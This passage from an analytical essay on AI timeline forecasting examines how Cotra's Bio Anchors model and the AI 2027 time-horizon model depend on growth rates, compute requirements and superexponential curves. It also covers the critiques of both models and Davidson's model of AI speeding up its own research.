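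Barnett concluded that the forecast should be later and more uncertain. Before reading the report he had expected transformative AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years, and he saw little reason to narrow that range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, agreed about the uncertainty but pointed out that Cotra's growth rates could be too low as well as too high. He therefore thought Barnett's argument should increase anyone's credence in general AI by 2030. He also suspected that computing for large AI training runs would fall in price faster than computing in general, at least for some years, because of specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic.

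Kokotajlo is right that both tails get thicker, but the late tail stretches further. In 2025, the medium-horizon requirement is about seven orders of magnitude away. Ignoring the ceilings, effective compute covers that distance in 17 years at Cotra's growth rate of 2.6x a year. Slowing growth to 2x a year adds seven years, while a comparable speed-up to 3.5x removes four. The ceilings lengthen the late tail even more. But for somebody deciding whether to prepare for 2030, a few extra percentage points of probability before that date may matter more than another decade on the late tail.

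Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a similar criticism, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes. He thought the model was overconfident because it represented the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Barnett had also objected to the single values, but Hobbhahn added that the rates themselves could change. Growth in Cotra's model slows near its ceilings but can never speed up, so the model excludes the possibility that better AI accelerates research. Replacing each number with a range of constant rates would address Barnett's objection but still exclude that possibility.

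Changing the growth inputs alone can shift the model's forecast by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people between June and October 2022, including 80 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' growth predictions into Cotra's model and kept her distribution of compute requirements. The superforecasters expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years and the largest training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million, with spending doubling every 8.4 years after that. With these inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and its median moved from around 2050 to around 2090.

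These inputs were already wrong when the comparison came out. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 50 million dollars training GPT-4 in 2022, more than the superforecasters expected anyone to spend two years later. The comparison is still a useful test of the model because it changes the growth rates without changing the compute requirement.

Kokotajlo instead kept Cotra's growth inputs, replaced her requirement distribution with one he found reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. He considered the requirement "by far" the most important input. At Cotra's growth rates, effective compute in 2030 would be about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, so his median requirement must have been about five orders of magnitude below hers. The anchors differ from one another by even more. In this model, then, actual disagreements between sensible forecasters about either the requirement or the growth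 inputs could move the median by decades.

### How much of the forecast is Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate model mostly amounts to an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of it, even enough to repeat evolution. He tested this by changing how much further hardware could improve in the model. With no further improvement, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance rose to 52% with an improvement of about 900x, and to 78% with Cotra's full seven orders of magnitude.

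Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that he never entirely understood nostalgebraist's objection. He argues that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a model is still useful for calculating a date from them. The growth rates help to show how far the objection holds. Until about 2040, hardware supplies 0.12 of the 0.42 orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year, or less than a third. The objection is therefore mostly wrong for the first half of the century, when bigger budgets and better algorithms contribute more. After algorithms and spending reach their ceilings, hardware supplies nine tenths of the growth. This makes the objection fair for the second half, where the evolution and long-horizon anchors depend almost entirely on decades of cheaper chips.

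The three probabilities also seem less strange given how wide the distribution is. Seven orders of magnitude of hardware progress add 44 percentage points, or about six per order of magnitude. A forecaster who spreads the requirement over more than twenty orders of magnitude will get roughly that gain per order of magnitude from any source of growth, whether hardware, money or algorithms.

Nostalgebraist briefly added that the 34% depended on a forecast of algorithmic progress that Cotra had hardly researched. Cotra herself had said that she spent the least time on this forecast of the model's four main components. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's work on image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two years or more because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not yet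 for a transformative task.

### Assumed and measured growth

In 2026, nearly six years after Cotra's forecast, Alexander compared its inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on hardware prices and on companies' willingness to spend, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her main error was on algorithmic progress, which she had assumed would be about 30% a year. The measured figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement every year.

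His totals need more care because *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses 3.6x for two different quantities. The first is the measured yearly growth in training compute, excluding algorithmic progress. Multiplying it by a threefold algorithmic gain gives the measured total of 10.7x. The second is the yearly growth that Cotra supposedly expected in effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress. Her inputs support the second figure only up to 2025. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, more than doubling every year, and then to grow much more slowly.

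| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.9x | 1.9x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.4x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.5x to 4.1x | 2.3x to 2.6x | 10.7x |

The published median of 2052 fits the lower figures, because covering twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 to 2052 takes average growth of 2.4x a year. Steady growth of 3.6x a year would have moved the median to about 2042. The gap between expected and measured growth is therefore wider than Alexander's comparison suggests, and it comes from both algorithms and training compute. Up to 2025, algorithms account for about four fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale. With the rates Cotra assumed for later years, they account for only a little over half, and the rest comes from training compute, whose growth she expected to slow.

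Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast very close to current expectations only if the ceiling on that progress is also removed, although Alexander writes that correcting the rate alone would have been enough. Cotra allowed algorithms to improve by at most a factor of 1,000 on the medium-horizon anchor. If they improved threefold each year, they would reach that ceiling in a little over six years, during 2026, and then stop improving. Under her original assumptions they reach it in 2040, still before the crossing. In the simplified calculation, raising the rate and keeping the ceiling therefore leaves the medium-horizon date at 2044. Removing the ceiling as well brings it forward to 2032. Also correcting the growth of training compute from 2025 onwards brings it to 2030, the same year that a recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives.

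A forecaster who checked the model by varying only its growth rates could easily have missed this. The most important assumption was how much algorithms could improve in total, and Cotra had even less evidence for that than for how fast they would improve. Her ceilings could still be right in some form, because the measured gains come from training today's models, and she had argued that progress towards a transformative task might be slower.

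### A stable median and a wide spread

Alexander could delete every anchor except the most plausible one, the medium horizon, and barely change the result. Cotra had placed equal probability above and below that anchor, so removing both sides leaves the median where it was. The same would be true if the other anchors were twice as far from the medium horizon.

The median is stable when a forecaster removes the low and high anchors together, but this doesn't show whether the requirement matters. Keeping only the short-horizon anchor would move the crossing from 2044 to 2035, and keeping only the long-horizon anchor would move it to 2063. Even Alexander's deletion greatly changes the range of dates, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are what make arrival in the 2020s or the 2070s plausible. In the full model, the 10th percentile is 2031 and the 90th is later than 2100.

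Alexander's remark that the differences between horizons barely matter holds only if growth is fast. Growth of 10.7x a year covers the three and a half orders of magnitude between the medium and long horizons in about three and a half years, but in Cotra's original model this takes 19 years.

Comments on the reply *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* discussed whether such an uncertain forecast was worth having. One objection was that publishing an estimate with that many caveats had been a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the method, asked what the anchors contributed if the same framework could yield 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs. Kokotajlo answered that adjusting the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, and that he hadn't simply chosen inputs to match them. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a way to think, but it implies that the forecast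 date depends on the inputs each user chooses.

### When a brain estimate can move the date by decades

Sarma and colleagues claim that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the date by decades. This is more plausible under the growth rates in Cotra's model than under recent ones. By the $1/g$ rule, a twenty-year delay requires an increase in the compute estimate of about twenty orders of magnitude at the measured rate, about eight at the rate Cotra assumed before her ceilings, and only 2.7 at the rate she assumed after them.

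The estimate of the brain's computing power affects the forecast more than this suggests, because it enters the formula for training compute twice. A higher estimate implies a larger model, which needs more computation per subjective second and, because it has more parameters, more training samples. Cotra calculates that a tenfold change in the model's computation per subjective second changes the training requirement by a factor of about 100. The brain estimate therefore has to change by only half as many orders of magnitude as the requirement. That is about ten orders of magnitude at the measured rate, four at Cotra's early rate, and one and a third (a factor of about 20) at her later rate.

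A factor of 20 is modest in this field, where Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 200. In the table below, the compute requirement starts from the medium-horizon median and changes by a factor of 100 for every tenfold change in the brain estimate. The last column assumes that algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020 and that effective compute grows 10.7x a year from 2025, with no ceilings.

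| Brain, FLOP/s | Requirement, FLOP | Crossing with Cotra's rates and ceilings | Crossing at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | 2032 | 2026 |
| $10^{14}$ | $3 \times 10^{32}$ | 2037 | 2028 |
| $10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2044 | 2030 |
| $10^{16}$ | $3 \times 10^{36}$ | 2059 | 2032 |
| $10^{17}$ | $3 \times 10^{38}$ | 2074 | 2034 |

Four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain's computing power correspond to a 42-year range of arrival dates on Cotra's assumptions, but only eight years at the measured growth rate. Sarma and colleagues' claim is therefore a fair description of the 2020 model, at least for anyone who thinks the brain is more powerful than Cotra did. A lower estimate changes the forecast less, because effective compute reaches the smaller requirement while all three sources of growth are still contributing. The claim would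 hold today only if growth slowed sharply within the next few years, before effective compute reaches the middle of Cotra's range.

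## Faster-than-exponential growth and the AI 2027 dispute

On Kurzweil's double-exponential curve, each extra order of magnitude of required compute delays general AI by slightly less than the one before. Under some other growth laws, these delays shrink so fast that effective compute passes every requirement, however large, before a single fixed date. A forecaster who trusts such a law can misjudge the requirement by many orders of magnitude and still get the date right to within months.

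The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at all cognitive work during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 together with a model of when AI would master coding. Critics soon argued that the model's growth curve largely predetermined its forecast.

### How growth reaches infinity at a finite date

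Under exponential growth, effective compute $E$ grows at a rate proportional to itself. Suppose the rate rises slightly faster than that:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE^{1+b}, \qquad b > 0.$$

Dividing by $E^{1+b}$ and integrating from a starting value $E_0$ at time zero gives

$$E(t)^{-b} = E_0^{-b} - ab\,t.$$

As $E$ grows, the left side shrinks towards zero. The right side reaches zero at a finite time, which is when effective compute becomes infinite:

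$$t_\infty = \frac{E_0^{-b}}{ab}.$$

Setting $E = R$ gives the time at which effective compute reaches the requirement:

$$t_R = t_\infty - \frac{R^{-b}}{ab}.$$

The crossing therefore comes $R^{-b}/(ab)$ before the infinity date. This gap gets smaller as $R$ gets larger, so very different requirements have nearly the same crossing date if both are large. In terms of $r$, the base-ten logarithm of the requirement, the delay per order of magnitude is

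$$\frac{dt_R}{dr} = \frac{\ln 10}{a}\,10^{-br},$$

which falls by a factor of $10^b$ with every order of magnitude.

For example, if effective compute starts out growing by one order of magnitude a year and $b = 0.1$, it becomes infinite after 4.3 years.

| Requirement, as a multiple of today's effective compute | Years at steady growth | Years with $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 3 | 2.2 |
| $10^6$ | 6 | 3.3 |
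| $10^{12}$ | 12 | 4.1 |
| $10^{20}$ | 20 | 4.3 |

Raising the requirement from $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$ costs eight years at steady growth and less than three months under the accelerating law.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a law like this must break down somewhere. The breakdown doesn't matter if it comes after effective compute reaches the requirement. But anyone who uses the law to dismiss uncertainty about the requirement needs it to hold up to the highest requirement they consider possible. If growth in the example falls back to one order of magnitude a year after the first six orders of magnitude, the last two rows of the table are eight years apart again.

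The date also depends heavily on $b$, which is hard to measure while growth still looks exponential. With $b = 0.05$, effective compute in the example becomes infinite after 8.7 years instead of 4.3. With $b = 0$, growth is exponential and effective compute never becomes infinite. The law that Kurzweil rejected, in which knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, has $b = 1$.

Under this law, each doubling takes $2^{-b}$ times as long as the one before. The AI 2027 model assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which is the same law with $b$ equal to about 0.15.

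### The 10% rule in the AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, applied the rule to AI's time horizon instead of its effective compute. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were growing roughly exponentially on a set of mostly software tasks. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that completed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

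The milestone in AI 2027 is a "superhuman coder", which is narrower than general AI. Such a system can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can. The company could also use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast. The forecast depends on the time horizon at which this becomes possible, much as other forecasts depend on the compute requirement.

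METR's data gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a first doubling time $T_0$ of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. They were unsure what would happen next. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, while Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first $n$ doublings take

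$$T_n = T_0\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}\right) = \frac{T_0\,(1 - 0.9^n)}{0.1}.$$

However large $n$ becomes, this never exceeds $T_0/0.1$, which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit in before about the end of 2028.

| Doublings from 15 minutes | Time horizon reached | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 months | 45 months |
| 20 | 131 years of work | 40 months | 90 months |
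| 40 | 137 million years of work | 44 months | 180 months |

Lifland's threshold was 80 times Jurkovic's. Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours. He noted that the people METR had timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so an AI with a one-month horizon might already automate much of AI research. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he raised the figure to ten years for METR's tasks because they have clearer feedback than real projects and METR hadn't always timed experts. The forecast counts a year of work as 2,000 hours, so ten years is 20,000 hours.

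| Growth of the time horizon | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 | 8 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 | 28 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 71 | 167 | 96 |

The same disagreement therefore shifts the forecast by eight months, more than two years or eight years, depending on the growth curve. The full model also adds some months for making the coder fast and cheap, and assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes over research. Both forecasters' final medians fell in 2027.

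Lifland's own uncertainty about the threshold was wider still, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, or about four orders of magnitude. Crossing that range takes 13 months in the superexponential case and 62 months in the exponential case.

It is easy to exaggerate how quickly the threshold stops mattering. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Lifland that a threshold 1,000 times higher would add only a few seconds close to the infinity date. Lifland answered that this depends on the strength of the acceleration. Under the 10% rule, going from a 10-year horizon to a 10,000-year one still takes about five months.

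### What the rule implies about compute

Effective compute stays finite in this model even when the time horizon becomes infinite. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's data, it rises by 2.5 orders of magnitude in the 29 months before the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold. The total rise is 3.2 orders of magnitude by Lifland's threshold and 3.9 by the date the horizon becomes infinite. Under the 10% rule, a huge range of opinions about how capable a superhuman coder must be therefore corresponds to a narrow range of compute requirements. Each extra order of magnitude of compute required still delays the superhuman coder by about a year.

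This differs from the law for $E$ above, where compute itself explodes, so even a huge error in the compute requirement has little effect on the forecast date. Here the requirement is small and fairly precise, provided the rule is right. If effective compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, every date in the superexponential row, including the infinity date, would be twice as far away.

Lifland told AXRP that investment and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their present pace for many more years unless AI automates a lot of work, so he now plots time horizons against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time. In its later model, the AI Futures Project uses time horizons to set the effective compute that automated coding requires.

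### titotal's critique

The most detailed attack on the model came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formula behind the 10% rule, which the forecast had described only in words. For a starting horizon $H_0$ and a shrink rate $\alpha$ (10% in the model), the horizon after time $t$ is

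$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative, so $H$ becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t = T_0/\alpha$. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. As titotal pointed out, a forecaster could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, set the threshold at a trillion years, and still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029. After $t = T_0/\alpha$ the formula is meaningless. With the model's central values, for example, it gives a complex number for the horizon in 2030.

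As titotal accepted, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation before then. But titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to choose this particular curve. They had also fixed $\alpha$ at 10% in every superexponential simulation, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes too, despite the error bars in METR's data.

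The project's own material gave inconsistent shrink rates. According to the caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website, each doubling got 15% easier. With the same $T_0$, that rate would bring the infinity date forward from 45 months to 30. Lifland confirmed that the graph didn't come from the model and was only meant to give a rough idea of it. The project later found that the graph's code hadn't applied the 15% rule correctly, and apologised for the error.

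titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. One followed the AI 2027 formula, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a shrink rate of 8.4%. In the other, the growth rate rises only gradually. Both have three adjustable parameters and fit the data about equally well. By 2030 the horizon is infinite on one curve and a few months long on the other.

The critique ends with six curves, none of which titotal endorsed. Each could be defended by giving some data points more weight than others.

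| Growth of the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 rule, with help from AI in research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential, at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth rate rises gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential, at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at ten hours | never | never |

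The gap between the two thresholds grows from nothing to four years as one reads down the table, and on the logistic curve neither date exists. A forecaster can't decide how much the threshold matters before choosing a curve, and in 2025 the data didn't choose one. (The two fastest curves have since failed. According to AXRP, METR's latest figure when Lifland recorded the episode was about 14 hours, and that was at a 50% success rate, which is easier than 80%.)

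In replies to the critique, Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit the data, that their choice of formula was fairly arbitrary, and that a better model would have included uncertainty about it. But Lifland thought that if growth accelerates at all, titotal's gradual curve is less plausible than his own. He also argued that no forecast of this kind can rest on data alone, and that using a model with inputs based on intuition is better than relying on intuition without a model.

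### The case for accelerating horizons

Lifland's main argument starts from METR's measure of a task's length, which is the time people need to complete it. He told AXRP that there will eventually be an AI that is a heavy favourite against the best human at practically every task. Such an AI would succeed at tasks of every length, which makes its time horizon infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers can build this AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

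The original forecast was less confident. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that an AI's horizon stays finite if its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, and that the people METR tested did succeed less often on longer tasks. titotal found infinite horizons hard to believe. A thousand-year task would take one computer science graduate a thousand years, and an AI that succeeded at 80% of such tasks would already be a superintelligence.

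The forecasters later answered that the comparison is with people, so the AI also gets time in proportion. They imagined human programmers working 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for a task, such a programmer could make 100 separate attempts. If each attempt has a 1.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.016)^{100} \approx 0.8.$$

That is enough for an 80% time horizon of any length, as long as each attempt has at least a 1.6% chance of success and the programmer can tell which attempt worked.

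The second condition is easiest to meet where results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly argues that on such software tasks, an AI that keeps noticing its mistakes and recovering from them can carry on indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Redwood Research thinks AI has already passed that point on these tasks, but that on many others it makes poor judgements and has trouble recognising them.

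Another argument is that AIs need fewer new skills for each further increase in task length. Lifland thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate things, whereas an AI that can complete a 100-year project must already be good at planning, breaking problems down and correcting its own errors, and needs little more for a 500-year project. The AI 2027 material roughly estimated that going from one week to one year might be twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. The 10% rule gives a ratio of about 1.7.

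titotal doubted that this holds for people, and doubted it even more for language models. An amateur can often finish a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a one-year job needs somebody with years of experience. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

The forecasters also cited the faster doubling since 2024. titotal replied that this could be a temporary bump or a new but steady pace, and the forecasters later agreed that it was weak evidence. They completely withdrew one other argument, that acceleration looked more likely because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had shown that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is.

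Of these arguments, the one about infinite horizons is the hardest to rebut, but it does little to narrow the range of dates. It implies only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point before the horizon becomes infinite. That could happen after the horizon reaches 100 years, which is above both thresholds for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in a footnote that they didn't know how much the argument showed about the range they were forecasting.

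Where the acceleration begins makes a large difference. Lifland later guessed, based on his own coding projects, that it becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. If every doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month of work, and the 10% rule applies only from then on, the infinity date is 87 months away instead of 45. In that case, the horizon reaches ten years of work in 65 months instead of 37.

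Lifland has nevertheless become more confident in acceleration, and told AXRP in 2026 that he now gives it a probability of about 90%, up from 45%. That probability covers a wide range of strengths, including cases where each doubling needs only 1% less effective compute than the last. Those cases are nearly exponential in practice, because there are too few doublings before the threshold for the 1% reductions to add up to much.

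### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user tested the model by changing only the starting horizon, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is too short for an AI to do anything useful. According to titotal, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The change makes the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter, which adds 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the 36 add more than 13 years. Under the 10% rule, they add 15 months at Jurkovic's threshold and eight months at Lifland's. The peak of the forecast hardly moves because it consists mostly of superexponential simulations.

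The median behaves differently because less than half of the simulations are superexponential. If nearly all of those finish before the others, the overall median falls among the fastest of the rest, at about their 9th percentile with Lifland's weights and their 17th with Jurkovic's. An exponential simulation that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs around 50 doublings, which take more than ten years even at two and a half months each.

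Lifland made this point in the model's defence, arguing that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 are very different results and that more than half of the simulations weren't superexponential. He also thought it reasonable for the peaks to coincide. The model assumes that compute and the number of researchers will grow more slowly from about 2029, so a breakthrough is most likely in the years just before then under many assumptions. If the horizon might accelerate, the earliest tenth of the outcomes should also stay early.

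Both sides were right about different parts of the distribution. A change of nearly eleven orders of magnitude moved the median eight years, or about nine months per order of magnitude. That is less than the 15 months that exponential growth with a 4.5-month doubling time would give, but far from zero. The peak and the early dates, on which the case for 2027 depended, came almost entirely from the assumed curve.

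Lifland conceded part of the objection. Even with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the model gave a 10% chance of superhuman coders within about a year, and he agreed that this was probably wrong. He said he had in effect tied the acceleration to the 2025 time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic now note that someone who starts from a much lower horizon should also give a lower probability to acceleration at that point. In a May 2025 update, Lifland changed the model so that acceleration becomes more likely as the horizon grows.

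He and his colleagues later proposed a better fix. The doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. Each halving of the starting horizon lengthens the first doubling time by a factor of 1/0.9. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years and the horizon would take 163 years to reach infinity, so the model no longer gives the absurd result.

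The same repair matters for realistic errors. If METR had overestimated the horizon of early 2025 by a factor of four, the AI of that time would have been two doublings further back. This would delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by six or seven weeks with $T_0$ held at 4.5 months, but by almost eleven months with the corrected doubling times. Even with the repair, very different thresholds are reached at nearly the same date, as long as the curve is right beyond today's horizon.

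The forecasters also defended themselves by saying they preferred another model. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of research tasks, and then how long it would take to close the remaining gaps with real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. The shape of the horizon curve matters less in that model. Lifland's median from it was December 2028, over a year later than the simpler model's August 2027. His overall median, which allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030. titotal thought the preferred model was worse in many ways, because it added several guesses that nobody could yet check.

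### What decides the date instead

Because the forecast hardly depends on the threshold, it depends more on the first doubling time, $T_0$, and the rate at which doubling times shrink, $\alpha$. The time to infinity is $T_0/\alpha$, so any percentage error in $T_0$ produces the same percentage error in the result. Halving $\alpha$ from 10% to 5% doubles the time to infinity from 45 months to 90.

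| Reduction in time per doubling | Months to infinity | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 45 | 73 |
| 1% | 450 | 43 | 68 |
| 5% | 90 | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 45 | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| 20% | 23 | 20 | 22 |

Halving the shrink rate delays the dates that matter to the forecast less than it delays the infinity date, because much of the progress toward a finite threshold happens before the acceleration has built up. Jurkovic's threshold is reached seven months later and Lifland's fourteen months later, which widens the gap between them from eight months to fifteen. An error in the shrink rate therefore changes both the forecast date and how much an error in the threshold would shift that date.

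The first doubling time matters more than the threshold. Across its 80% interval, from 2.5 to 9 months, the wait for a ten-year horizon under the 10% rule ranges from 21 to 74 months. That 53-month range is four times as wide as the 13-month range from Lifland's uncertainty about the threshold. Under exponential growth, the ranges are 106 months for the doubling time and 62 for the threshold, so acceleration narrows both, but it narrows the threshold's range much more.

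Forecasters can measure the doubling time from recent models, but they have much less evidence for the shrink rate. Lifland told AXRP that he set it mainly by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. He then chose the value that fitted them best, giving a little weight to past data. The formula didn't match his intuitions well because it accelerated too early, but he found no better one that was equally simple. He said the method's two biggest limitations are that the curve's shape is hard to set and that people disagree wildly about the capability an automated coder needs.

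In the May 2025 update, Lifland let the shrink rate vary between simulations, as titotal thought he should have done from the start. Lifland and Jurkovic report that this change moved the median by only one month. The shrink rate still matters, as the compute requirement does in Cotra's model, because a different central value would move the median.

Other corrections moved the date further. The May update as a whole moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because it treated diminishing returns to research more carefully. An error in the code for research speed-ups, found after titotal's critique, alone accounted for about nine months. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, full automation of coding came three to five years later than in the original forecast, in large part because the group expected less help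 from AI before that point. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

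## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

In the AI 2027 model, the acceleration came mostly from an assumption about the growth curve. In other models, it happens because AI does part of the research that improves AI, so effective compute grows faster and the next AI can do more of the research. In Davidson's model, the best known of this kind, raising the requirement by an order of magnitude delays general AI by about two years. The $1/g$ rule suggests a short delay, because effective compute in these models is growing very fast by the time it reaches the requirement. But the rule assumes that the growth curve stays the same when the requirement changes, and in Davidson's model it doesn't.

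### How AI enters its own research

Cotra fixed the growth rates of hardware and algorithms in advance. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains the two main changes in Davidson's model. Research spending drives progress in both hardware and algorithms, and AI can do some of that research long before it can do everything.

The model measures AI's abilities by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily do, weighted by their economic value. "Readily" means that a business could switch to AI profitably and within a year. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all of these tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. The model interpolates between these two points.

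That gap of four orders of magnitude is very uncertain. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of the tasks, a model three times larger might be enough to cross the whole gap, and training it would take only about ten times as much compute. But AI has unusual strengths, such as memorising enormous amounts of text, that may let it automate many tasks long before it can do the hardest ones. Davidson notes that language models look likely to solve some benchmarks with four orders of magnitude less training compute than others.

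Once AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, it could add about 10 trillion dollars a year to world output. When Davidson wrote, the world was spending about 100 billion dollars a year on hardware research and 20 billion on AI software research, so investors would have good reason to spend much more. Davidson also expected that, by the 20% mark, AI would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In the simulations, automation cuts the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

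### The condition for acceleration

Both Davidson's model and *GATE* use a standard equation from the economics of growth. For algorithms, it is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda},$$

where $S$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot S$ is how fast it is rising, and $I$ is the amount of research going on. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below one, because twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent $\phi$ measures how much harder further improvements become as researchers use up the easy ideas, and $\theta$ is a constant.

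The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_S$. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\dot g_S}{g_S} = \lambda\,g_I - \phi\,g_S,$$

where $g_I$ is the growth rate of research input. Progress accelerates as long as $\lambda g_I > \phi g_S$, so research input has to grow fast enough to outrun the increasing difficulty.

If people do all the research and their number grows at a constant rate, $g_S$ settles at $(\lambda/\phi)\,g_I$ and algorithms improve exponentially. The ratio $\lambda/\phi$ is the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of research input eventually brings. Davidson set it to 1.25 for software, which means research input has to grow 2.4-fold a year for algorithms to improve threefold a year.

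If AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips do more of it. With a fixed stock of chips, $g_I$ then equals $g_S$, and progress accelerates if $\lambda > \phi$. GATE's estimates for research labour are $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\phi = 0.32$, which also give a ratio $\lambda/\phi$ of 1.25. Efficiency would then follow the finite-time growth law with $b = 0.08$, and each doubling would take about 5% less time than the last. Kokotajlo thought a ratio of 2.5 fitted the evidence better, which would make the acceleration much stronger. A growing stock of chips adds to the acceleration and can sustain it for a while even if $\lambda$ is slightly below $\phi$.

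The loop is much weaker while people still do a substantial part of the work. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks almost instantly and people concentrate on the rest, research becomes at most $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. The limit is twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so most of the acceleration comes late. A single jump in automation also raises the growth rate only temporarily, because researchers reach the harder problems sooner.

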